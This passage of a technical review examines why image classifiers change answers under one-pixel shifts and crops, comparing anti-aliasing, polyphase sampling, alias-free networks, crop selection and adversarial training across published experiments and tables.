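All of these tests used whole or nearly whole pictures. The 2019 count also covered small regions, where fragility was most common. Large models could have many more fragile regions in small crops than these figures suggest, or fewer if their varied training included enough close-ups.

Some of the instability reflects hard questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Its answer stayed the same under every visual change for 71% of the questions, and 88% of those answers were correct. This implies an accuracy of only about 56% on the rest, which is little better than guessing because the questions offer two possible answers. When a model is close to guessing, a visual change can easily alter its answer.

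Difficulty is only part of the explanation, however. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of their correctly classified pictures 44 classifiers would get wrong when someone photographed the pictures from a screen. Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures with the lowest original confidence included 58% of the failures. The 20% ranked most at risk by the classifiers' responses to artificial corruptions included 67%. Some pictures are evidently unstable in a way that the classifier's confidence in the original does not reveal.

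None of these experiments gave people the same pictures and questions. A one-pixel shift would presumably almost never change how a person names a clearly visible object, but this is much less certain for counting or physics problems. Someone who counts the people in a crowded photograph twice may get different totals even when the picture is unchanged.

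## Do larger pooling and anti-aliasing help?

Changes to a network's design can make its predictions completely stable under cyclic shifts, which move a picture but keep all its content. The same designs improve stability under crop shifts, where new pixels enter at one edge, but do not guarantee it. Larger pooling makes a network much less sensitive to an object's position but hardly reduces the number of fragile regions.

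### Why subsampling breaks stability

When a pattern moves in the input to a convolutional layer, a filter's response to it moves too but otherwise stays the same. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each filter's map of responses with its average. Moving the responses does not change their average, so a network built only from convolutional layers and global average pooling would give the same answer wherever the pattern was.

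Most networks also discard positions between layers. This subsampling saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. The stride is the spacing between the positions that remain. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second position in each direction, or a quarter of the total.

Zhang shows the effect on a row of eight numbers, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max pooling with a window and stride of 2 takes the larger number in each pair, which gives 0 1 0 1. If the row moves one place to the left, it becomes 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, and the same pooling gives 1 1 1 1, which doubles the average of the output.

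The result is certain to repeat only when the shift is a multiple of the stride, and strides multiply from layer to layer. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined stride is 60, so they expect exact stability for only one in 3,600 possible shifts (60 × 60).

According to the sampling theorem, subsampling preserves a signal completely only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A response that changes sharply from one position to the next contains high frequencies, and sampling it too coarsely turns these into false low frequencies, an effect called aliasing. Azulay and Weiss proved that if a filter's responses are smooth enough to satisfy the theorem, their average over the sampled positions is the same wherever the pattern is. A filter that responds only when a dog's nose is exactly at the centre of its view fails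 this condition. With a stride of 2, it detects the nose at even positions and misses it at odd ones.

The simplest remedy is to remove subsampling, so that the network keeps every position. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network this way on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of the ordinary version, and its predictions never changed when a picture moved on a black background, even at sizes not used in training. But on large pictures the computation becomes impractical. Zhang estimates that removing the stride from a VGG network would multiply the computation by 4 in the second group of layers and by 256 in the fifth.

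In some older networks, the final fully connected layers also make the output sensitive to shifts, because they have separate weights for each position. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* reports that replacing these layers with global average pooling cut the average relative loss under shifts on ImageNet from 0.09 to 0.05 and removed 98% of the trainable weights. The paper attributes the remaining sensitivity to subsampling in the pooling layers.

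### The pooling experiment

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether larger pooling would also remove fragile regions. In the small AlexNet from their data augmentation experiment, they enlarged the window of the second pooling layer in steps, from three pixels to the whole picture. With the largest window, the layer keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs. They also gave the convolutional layers a stride of one.

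They first tested object location by shrinking CIFAR-10 pictures, placing them on a black background at every possible position and checking whether a one-pixel move changed the label. For pictures 12 pixels wide, the label changed in 75% of cases with the small window and 10% with the largest. The remaining changes were mostly near the edge of the background, where the filters run into the border.

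They then shifted regions of ordinary pictures, as in the count of fragile regions. For regions 12 pixels wide, the largest window reduced the number of shifts that changed the label by roughly 10%, but about 65% still changed it.

Both tests counted all changes of label, so the 65% includes regions where one wrong label changed to another, which are not fragile in the usual sense. Srivastava and colleagues also counted changes in correctness and again found that larger pooling reduced them little or not at all, depending on the region size. Accuracy on crops hardly changed either, so it does not complicate this comparison as it did for data augmentation.

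Their explanation is that shifting a region removes one column of pixels at the border and brings in another. If a filter's strongest response came from the lost column, or the new column produces a stronger one, the output of the pooling layer changes. When a shrunken picture moves across a black background, all of its content stays in view, so each filter's strongest response should stay the same.

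Srivastava and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can lose most of its sensitivity to an object's location and keep most of its fragile regions. They conclude that fragility is independent of this sensitivity, which is too strong because subsampling could still contribute to both. The regions were also tiny. A new column of pixels is a twelfth of a 12-pixel region but less than half a percent of a standard ImageNet crop, so new pixels may matter much less in the crop.

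They also tried a design based on the human eye, which has sharp vision only near the centre of gaze. *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017) describes an eccentricity-dependent network by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues, in which the filters cover larger areas further from the centre. The model favours stability under changes of size over changes of position. People can correct for an object's position by moving their eyes, but to correct for its apparent size they would have to move closer or further away.

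The version that Srivastava and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 combined a 20-by-20-pixel view of each picture at full resolution with a view of the whole picture at half resolution. This network had fewer fragile regions, but the researchers describe the remaining gap between it and people as big. They give the results only as graphs.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, since blurring removes high frequencies. Zhang added this step to several networks. He split max pooling into two operations, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding some positions, and put a small blurring filter between them. In the example of eight numbers, a three-number filter with the weights 1, 2, 1 changes the two results to 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are closer together and have the same average.

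In a linear network, enough blurring would solve the problem. But networks also apply a nonlinear function to each response, usually the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Azulay and Weiss use two signals of seven numbers to show how this function undoes the benefit of blurring. Each signal has a single 1, and the two 1s are in neighbouring positions. They blur both signals with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second number, and then set everything below 5 to zero.

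| Step | Signal | Sum | Shifted signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Sampled | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| After the nonlinearity | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

After sampling, the two signals have the same sum, so global average pooling would give the same result for both. But the first signal's total is split between two middling values, while the second signal has one high value. Only the high value passes the threshold of 5, so the sums become 0 and 6. (A standard ReLU would also subtract the threshold, making the second sum 1, but the two sums would still differ.) The outcome depends on the thresholds the network learns, so blurring alone cannot guarantee stability.

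Blurring helps much more in some tests than in others. On CIFAR-10 under cyclic shifts, this five-number filter cut label changes in Zhang's VGG network by 69%. On ImageNet under crop shifts, it cut them in a similar VGG network by only 20%, from 10.8% to 8.7%. The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 were almost identical, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. From that gain in accuracy alone, we would expect label changes to fall by only about 3%, so the blurring itself made the network steadier. Doubling the number of layers helped less, reducing label changes by just 0.6 percentage points.

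The pictures and the size of the shifts also differed between the two datasets, so the type of shift may not fully explain the different results. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks with their own protocols and found a relatively small benefit. A one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time for shrunken photographs on a black background, and up to 20% of the time for crops unlike the training pictures.

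Zhang also let the network adjust the blurring filter during training. Accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Nothing in training directly favours keeping a blur that improves only consistency.

### Polyphase sampling

Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić proposed a different approach, adaptive polyphase sampling, in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. A layer with a stride of 2 can keep any of four grids of positions, starting from an even or odd row and an even or odd column. Ordinary networks always keep the same grid, but adaptive polyphase sampling keeps the one with the largest sum of squared values.

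A row of numbers has only two such grids. In the row 3 1 0 2 0 0 0 0, the odd places hold 3 0 0 0, with an energy of 9, and the even places hold 1 2 0 0, with an energy of 5, so the layer keeps 3 0 0 0. Moving the row one place to the right gives 0 3 1 0 2 0 0 0. Now the even places hold 3 0 0 0, and the layer keeps the same numbers. An ordinary layer that always keeps the odd places would have switched from 3 0 0 0 to 0 1 2 0.

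The values kept after sampling are identical, so the nonlinearity cannot make them differ. Chaman and Dokmanić measured 100% consistency under cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10, even before training. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained without shifted pictures rose from 92.0% to 94.0%, although Azulay and Weiss had warned that guaranteed stability might lower accuracy when most photographs have similar compositions. When training included random shifts, the ordinary network was about as accurate as one with polyphase sampling and blurring, at 94.3% against 94.6%.

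The guarantee did not cover crops. To test this, Chaman and Dokmanić added a three-pixel black border to each picture and cut out a randomly placed square of the original size.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Consistency, cyclic shifts | Consistency, crop shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subsampling | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Five-number blur | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Polyphase sampling | 100% | 95.1% |
| Polyphase sampling and five-number blur | 100% | 96.3% |

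Polyphase sampling clearly beat blurring under cyclic shifts but did no better under crop shifts. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that small differences at the border grow from layer to layer and spread across the whole image. Their test was also mild, since the pixels that entered were black and showed no new part of the scene. A real change of framing could be harder.

The cyclic guarantee does not hold when maps inside the network have an odd size, because an odd-sized row does not divide evenly into two grids. With pictures 30 pixels wide, which lead to such maps, consistency fell to 98.1%.

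A network can also be stable without being accurate. On upside-down pictures, the polyphase network was still 100% consistent but only 45% accurate. A network trained with random shifts was equally accurate and 85% consistent.

*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) describes a method that learns which grid to keep, instead of always keeping the one with the most energy. The method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.6% to 69.1%, according to figures that Shifman and Weiss collected.

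Vision transformers need a similar correction, because cutting a picture into patches on a fixed grid also subsamples it. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, 2023) reports that small shifts lowered the accuracy of Twins, a transformer design, from 80.6% to 62.4%. Choosing the grid by a polyphase rule brought consistency to 100%. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) also reports 100% consistency, again under cyclic shifts, after choosing the set of patches with the most energy.

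### Alias-free networks

Polyphase sampling works for whole-pixel shifts, but camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) designed a network that is also stable under fractional shifts. They returned to blurring and dealt with the nonlinearity that had limited it.

The ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, which can create arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite resolution is fine enough to hold its output. A polynomial creates only a limited range. Squaring a wave, for example, at most doubles its frequency:

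cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ

Michaeli and colleagues therefore replaced the usual nonlinearity with a polynomial of degree 2. For a polynomial of degree d, their method has four steps:

1. Enlarge the map of responses by a factor of (d + 1)/2, which makes room for the new frequencies.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
3. Remove the frequencies that the original resolution cannot hold.
4. Shrink the map back to its original size.

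They also changed the subsampling and the layers that rescale responses, so that no step causes aliasing. They proved that the output stays exactly the same after any cyclic shift by a whole or fractional number of pixels, if interpolation between pixels is ideal.

Shifman and Weiss tested this network under crop shifts, which the proof does not cover. Its design is based on ConvNeXt, so the small ConvNeXt-T is a natural comparison. At least one shift of one pixel changed the label for 10.2% of pictures with ConvNeXt-T and 2.7% with the alias-free network. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 24.8% and 12.3%. Their harder test checks whether a shifted picture keeps the same closest match. One-pixel shifts changed the match for 40.8% of pictures with ConvNeXt-T and 10.2% with the alias-free network.

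These results bear on Srivastava and colleagues' explanation. Moving a crop one pixel sideways is the same as shifting the image cyclically and then replacing one column. The cyclic shift does not affect the alias-free network's output, so its remaining label changes must all come from the new pixels. If new pixels affect ConvNeXt-T to roughly the same extent, they cause only about a quarter of its label changes, and the movement of existing pixels causes the rest. The 2019 result for 12-pixel regions was nearly the reverse, probably because the new column is a far larger part of a tiny region. Anti-aliasing may therefore reduce fragile regions considerably when they cover most of a photograph and much less when they are small, but no one seems to have counted them in an alias-free network.

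The alias-free network classified 74.9% of the 1,000 test pictures correctly, compared with 78.3% for ConvNeXt-T. This difference may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the alias-free network's published accuracy on all 50,000 validation pictures is 82.1%.

Michaeli and Soudry extended the approach to transformers in October 2025. Their Alias-Free ViT is based on XCiT, whose attention layers compare features summed over the whole picture instead of comparing every patch with every other. These sums don't change when all the patches move together. For the small version, consistency under cyclic shifts rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. A polyphase version reached 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts. For half-pixel shifts it reached only 94.0%, compared with 99.4% for the alias-free version.

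They also tested more realistic shifts. In one experiment, they moved the crop by up to six pixels in each direction, so part of the scene left the view. In another, they moved the picture by fractions of a pixel and estimated the new values by averaging neighbouring ones. In both experiments, the alias-free model classified the most pictures correctly under every shift, ahead of the original XCiT, the polyphase version and three other transformers. The lead under crop shifts is informative because nothing in the model's design guarantees it. However, they show the results only as curves.

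The improvement makes training much slower. The small model took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the original and 98 for the polyphase version. Michaeli and Soudry also gave up the exact guarantee, because using polynomial nonlinearities throughout lowered the accuracy of their smallest model from 70.4% to 65.8%. They kept the usual nonlinearity and accepted a little aliasing.

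### Choosing the crop

Shifman and Weiss leave the network as it is and change its input. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, starts from a picture of n × n pixels and passes only a smaller square of k × k pixels to the network:

1. Find every k × k crop of the picture. There are (n − k + 1)² of them.
2. Give each crop a score, using a fixed formula that depends only on the pixels inside it.
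3. Drop crops at the edge of the range and crops that do not score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
4. Pass the highest-scoring crop that remains to the network, and use the output as the answer for the whole picture.

If the camera turns slightly, the new picture still contains most of the same crops, with the same scores. If the same crop wins, the network receives the same pixels and must give the same answer. The winning crop does not need to frame the object well. One of the two scoring formulas multiplies the pixels by fixed random numbers, adds up the results and takes a remainder, so the choice is practically arbitrary. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which favours areas that stand out from their surroundings.

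The guarantee comes from counting crops. Suppose the picture can shift by up to d pixels in each direction. All the shifted versions together contain (n − k + 1 + 2d)² different crops, and (n − k + 1 − 2d)² of these appear in every version. If the best crop of all is among the shared ones, every version selects it. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of this is

((n − k + 1 − 2d) / (n − k + 1 + 2d))²

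For n = 256, k = 150 and d = 1, this gives (105/109)², or about 93%. The percentage is lower for larger crops, which contain more of the object but leave fewer positions to choose from, so the chosen crop is more likely to lie near the edge.

| Crop size (n = 256) | Shifts up to 1 pixel | Up to 3 pixels | Up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 78% | 48% | 9% |
| 150 | 93% | 80% | 51% |
| 100 | 95% | 86% | 63% |

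These are lower bounds on how often the label stays the same under every shift, because a network may well give two different crops the same label. They assume that the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, which is only approximately true for a real scoring formula. They also apply only to shifts of whole pixels.

The main experiment used pictures 224 pixels wide and crops 140 pixels wide. For these sizes, the bound at one pixel is 91%. The table gives the results with the Mexican hat filter. The last two columns show how many pictures kept their label under every crop shift, first without crop selection and then with it.

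| Network | Accuracy | Stable, 1 pixel | Stable, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% → 72.9% | 89.8% → 97.9% | 75.2% → 83.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% → 78.9% | 94.4% → 98.5% | 85.7% → 87.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% → 65.8% | 85.4% → 97.8% | 65.3% → 83.2% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% → 82.4% | 93.5% → 98.8% | 84.2% → 89.5% |

All four networks became much steadier under one-pixel shifts, though their accuracy fell. DINOv2's closest match stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for 95.1% of pictures, up from 62.4%.

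Shifman and Weiss describe the loss of accuracy as modest, about one percentage point. DINOv2 was close to that, losing 1.7 points with this filter and 1.5 with the random one, but the two ConvNeXt networks lost about five points each. Some loss is unsurprising, because a crop of 140 pixels covers only 39% of a 224-pixel picture. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method selects crops of 224 pixels from pictures of 256, but the guarantee at one pixel would drop to 78%.

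ConvNeXt-T with crop selection was slightly steadier than the similarly designed alias-free network at one pixel (97.9% against 97.3%), but less steady at nine (83.0% against 87.7%) and about two points less accurate. But crop selection needs no training, so engineers can apply it to the best network available.

The method also works for cyclic shifts if the crops can wrap around the edges of the picture. Every shifted version then contains the same crops, which guarantees 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts. DINOv2's accuracy in this test was 83.9%, compared with 84.1% without crop selection.

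### Does crop selection remove fragility?

Crop selection helps avoid fragile regions by making it less likely that a small shift will move the network's input from one cell of its correctness map to another. It does not remove those regions, because the network's weights, and therefore the map, stay the same.

This may be enough for someone who needs steady answers from a camera, because the network and the selection step together form a classifier that changes its answers less often. But the selection step can also consistently pick a crop that the network gets wrong, even though the network would have classified a neighbouring crop correctly.

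When the selected crop does change, the new one may come from a distant part of the picture, so the input can change far more than it would in a one-pixel shift. This caused few failures in the experiment. By the counting argument, one-pixel shifts should have changed the selected crop for about 9% of pictures, but DINOv2's label changed for only 1.2%, so the old and new crops evidently received the same label in most cases. The test pictures made this more likely, because every 224-pixel crop of them contains the object.

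Small regions would be a harder test. In a region 75 pixels wide, a crop with the same proportions as in the experiment would be 47 pixels wide. The bound for one-pixel shifts would fall from 91% to (27/31)², or 76%, and the network would receive only 39% of a region that may already show just a fragment of the object. The selection would also have to come before any resizing, because enlarging two neighbouring regions separately gives their shared pixels slightly different values, so the crops would no longer match exactly.

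## Do defences against adversarial examples help on natural images?

Defences against adversarial examples probably do little to reduce fragile regions, but the evidence is indirect. Srivastava and colleagues did not test any of these defences and only cited earlier work showing that the defences gave incomplete protection against the attacks they were designed to stop. No one seems to have counted fragile regions in an adversarially trained network since then. The evidence comes from related tests on shifted and rotated pictures, neighbouring video frames and newly collected photographs.

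### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is the most common defence. Engineers train the network on pictures that an algorithm has altered to cause the largest possible error, within a set limit. In the notation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, training solves

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

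Here θ is the network's weights, x is a picture, y is its label, δ is the alteration, S is the set of allowed alterations and L is the error. On CIFAR-10, each colour value can usually change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed alteration, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to withstand it.

Finding the exact worst alteration is impractical, so the software approximates it:

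1. Add a small random alteration to the picture, within the limit.
2. Calculate, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction, typically 2 on the 255-point scale.
4. Bring any value that has passed the limit back to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually until there have been ten rounds.
6. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error on the altered picture.

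The attack has to start again for each training step, because the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer be the worst one. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step therefore takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Why a limit on pixel changes does not cover a shift

A one-pixel shift looks like a smaller change than an adversarial alteration, but it usually breaks the limit by a wide margin. Take a row of six pixels that crosses the edge of a dark object against a bright wall, and move the picture one pixel to the left:

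| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 20, 20, 20, 220, 220, 220 |
| Shifted | 20, 20, 220, 220, 220, 220 |
| Change | 0, 0, 200, 0, 0, 0 |

One pixel has changed by 200, 25 times the limit of 8. An attack within this limit could raise the dark pixels to 28 and lower the bright ones to 212, but it could not move the edge.

A softer edge gives a similar result. If the values rise evenly as 20, 60, 100, 140, 180, 220, a shift changes five of the six pixels by 40. The whole picture stays within the limit only if no two neighbouring pixels differ by more than 8, which is true of a clear sky but of very few objects.

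The limit also allows many changes that no shift could produce. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the attack can change each one separately, whereas a one-pixel shift can go in only eight directions. Resistance to one kind of change does not guarantee resistance to the other. Adversarial training could still help with shifts if it taught the network to use more stable features in general, but only experiments can show whether it does.

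### Tests on shifts and rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They shifted each picture by up to three pixels in each direction, rotated it by up to 30 degrees and filled the empty space with black. They counted a picture as correctly classified only if the network got it right under every shift and rotation on a fixed grid.

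| Network | Unaltered pictures | Every shift | Every combination of shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.6% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training on pixel changes | 80.2% | 59.0% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, standard training | 99.3% | 89.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training on pixel changes | 98.7% | 34.1% | 1.2% |

Adversarial training made the network much more sensitive to shifts on MNIST but made little difference on CIFAR-10. There, the standard network lost 29% of its correct answers under the worst shift and the adversarially trained network lost 26%, though it had fewer correct answers to begin with. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that resistance to pixel changes and resistance to shifts and rotations are largely separate.

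The loss of accuracy also affects fragile regions. With accuracy p and correlation r between neighbouring results, the rate of flips is proportional to p(1 − p)(1 − r). A fall in p from 92.6% to 80.2% multiplies p(1 − p) by 2.3. For regions that cover nearly the whole picture, adversarial training would therefore have to cut 1 − r by more than half to keep the number of flips the same. It might reduce flips more easily in small regions, where accuracy is often below one half and a further loss lowers p(1 − p).

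### Training against the shifts themselves

Engineers can also keep the min-max problem and change the set S to contain shifts and rotations instead of pixel changes. The usual attack, which follows the direction of increasing error, then works badly. On ImageNet, it left a standard network with 63.1% accuracy, while trying every combination of shift and rotation on a grid lowered accuracy to 31.4%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the error had many small peaks as a picture moved or turned, so an attack that only moves towards higher error tends to get stuck on a low peak.

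A method called worst-of-k replaced the search. At each training step, it makes k randomly altered copies of the picture and trains the network on the copy with the largest error. With k = 10, training took about six times as long.

On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under every combination of shift and rotation to 69.2%, compared with 58.9% for training on one random copy. The ImageNet results show where the improvement came from:

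| ImageNet training | Unaltered pictures | Every shift | Every rotation | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 66.0% | 45.7% | 47.3% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 52.8% |

Worst-of-ten training greatly reduced failures under rotation, but under shifts alone it did hardly better than standard training with random crops. The shifts were large, up to 24 pixels in a picture 299 pixels wide, so the method could still help more with one-pixel shifts, though the ImageNet results give little reason to expect a big reduction in fragile regions.

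Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several randomly altered copies of each test picture and took the most common label. Together with worst-of-ten training, this raised accuracy under every combination to 56% on ImageNet. Voting could make the final answer less dependent on any single crop, though it cannot change the network's correctness map.

Yang and colleagues, whose consistency penalty also worked with worst-of-ten training, report that their approach did better on shifts and rotations than networks designed to handle them. Neither approach can guarantee stability, though. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) shows that, even after adversarial training on rotations, a network's probability for the right label was unstable as a single picture was turned through a full circle.

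*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the idea to other natural changes. It proposes using a model of how pictures vary to generate the worst-case training examples, instead of designing a new network for each kind of change.

For cyclic shifts, however, changing the network's design has worked much better than adversarial training has in these experiments. Michaeli and Soudry tested their alias-free transformer under every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, and under shifts of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps. In both tests, the small version lost less than 1% of its accuracy under the worst shift, while the ordinary transformer of the same size lost about 14%.

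### Does resistance to one change weaken resistance to another?

The MNIST result suggests that protecting a network against pixel changes can make it worse at handling shifts. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this must happen in a simplified two-class problem.

Each picture in their problem has one strong clue at a known position and many weak clues spread over the other pixels. Small changes to every pixel can overturn all the weak clues at once, but they cannot overturn the strong one. A network that resists pixel changes must therefore rely on the strong clue. A shift or rotation can hide that clue among the weak ones, so a network that resists movement must ignore it and rely on the weak clues instead. No network can do both. If the strong clue can move to N positions, the average error against the two attacks is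 at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

The second term shrinks as N grows, so the error approaches 1/2, the same as guessing. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

Natural images contain many more kinds of clue, and the conflict on CIFAR-10 was much milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on images with pixel values changed by up to 4 out of 255, on shifted and rotated images, or on whichever of the two caused the larger error. They tested the networks on 1,000 images.

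| Training | Average accuracy against the two attacks | Accuracy against the worse attack on each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Shifts and rotations | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Worse of the two | 72.4% | 65.7% |

The network trained on pixel changes was 71.0% accurate against pixel attacks, which implies about 9% accuracy against shifts and rotations, compared with 5.9% for the standard network. Adversarial training on pixel changes therefore gave almost no protection against shifts and rotations but, unlike on MNIST, it did not reduce accuracy against them.

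Training on both attacks worked reasonably well. The network's accuracy against the worse attack was about five percentage points below the 71.0% it could have reached if the two defences did not conflict. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attack combined a smaller movement with a smaller pixel change, so protection against each change separately did not fully carry over to the two together.

Tramèr and Boneh also found that networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy in training. As with shifted crops, a network can meet the training goal almost perfectly and still fail on new pictures. Most test pictures were either safe from both attacks or vulnerable to both, which suggests that some pictures are easier to classify reliably.

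Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random shifts and rotations instead of the worst-case ones. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained against larger pixel changes were less consistent under shifts and rotations. Training with larger shifts or rotations also made networks easier to fool with pixel changes.

Some of the fall in consistency may come from lower accuracy. The shifts also ranged up to 80% of the picture's width, so the results are better evidence about large movements than about one-pixel shifts.

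Their exact figures are for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 180 degrees and pixel changes of up to 8:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Pixel attacks | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Pixel attacks, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotations, then pixel attacks | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
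| Rotations, then gradually stronger versions of both | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

When Kamath and colleagues trained a network on one change and then the other, it lost nearly all the benefit of the first stage. Training on both together and gradually making them harder gave the best compromise, but accuracy on unaltered pictures was 26 points lower than with standard training. A half-turn is a severe test, so training for small shifts would probably reduce accuracy much less.

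Later work confirms that a remedy usually protects only against the change it targets. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark of 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 strengths, where accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing. Architectural changes can be just as specific. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, pooling made networks steadier under shifts but did not help with changes in size, and some networks without it did better under rotation.

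*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) tries to avoid the conflict by building resistance to rotation and changes of size into a network's layers. The aim is to protect the network from pixel attacks as well, without adversarial training.

### Video frames

Neighbouring video frames are a more natural test because nobody has altered the pictures. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames before it and ten after it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers removed frames that had the wrong label or looked noticeably different from the chosen one, for instance because the camera had moved quickly or a dog's face had come into view. They kept 81% of the pairs of chosen and neighbouring frames.

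The researchers took videos from two collections and compared accuracy on the chosen frames with accuracy on the worst frame in each group. This comparison resembles a test for loose fragility, since one misclassified neighbour counts as a failure, but it counts only changes from right to wrong.

| Collection and network | Chosen frame | Worst similar frame | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
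| ImageNet-Vid, standard ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 22% |
| ImageNet-Vid, adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 | 54.3% | 40.8% | 25% |
| YouTube-BB, standard ResNet-50 | 57.0% | 43.8% | 23% |
| YouTube-BB, adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 | 53.6% | 43.2% | 19% |

The adversarially trained network lost a slightly larger share of its correct answers than the standard network on one collection and a slightly smaller share on the other. It was also less accurate on the worst frames in both. The two networks have different designs, so adversarial training may not account for all of these differences.

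Further training on video frames helped much more. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst frames to 65.7% on ImageNet-Vid and 82.0% on YouTube-BB. The gap between the chosen and worst frames hardly changed on ImageNet-Vid and shrank by less than four points on YouTube-BB, so most of the gain came from better accuracy overall. Training on noisy, blurred or compressed pictures did not make the networks steadier, which is evidence against video compression causing most of the failures.

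Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, looked at the same videos with a much larger set of 204 networks. They separated stability from accuracy by first working out how well a standard network of a given accuracy usually does on the harder pictures. The effective robustness of a network f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

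Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the harder one, and β gives the usual value of acc₂ for a standard network with the same acc₁. A positive ρ means that the network does better on the harder test than standard networks with the same ordinary accuracy usually do. Relative robustness is the change in acc₂ when engineers add a defence to a network.

Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 on YouTube-BB. This is the best evidence that adversarial training makes networks steadier under small natural changes. But average relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues report for ResNet-50 networks, was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid and −0.7 on YouTube-BB. Adversarial training reduced accuracy by more than the added stability recovered, so an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the worst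 frames correctly.

EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained in an ordinary way, partly on 300 million additional images, did better. It combined high accuracy with an effective robustness of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid and 7.4 points on YouTube-BB.

Objects can move, turn or deform between frames, so these results do not isolate the effect of a shift. Taori and colleagues used networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, some of them adversarially. Counting fragile regions in these networks would be a more direct test. At five minutes per photograph, the 2019 search would take about 42 hours for 500 photographs.

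### Newly collected photographs

Taori and colleagues also tested whether defences help on photographs from a new source. They used ImageNetV2, a second test set that researchers collected by following the original ImageNet procedure, and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between resistance to pixel attacks and effective robustness.

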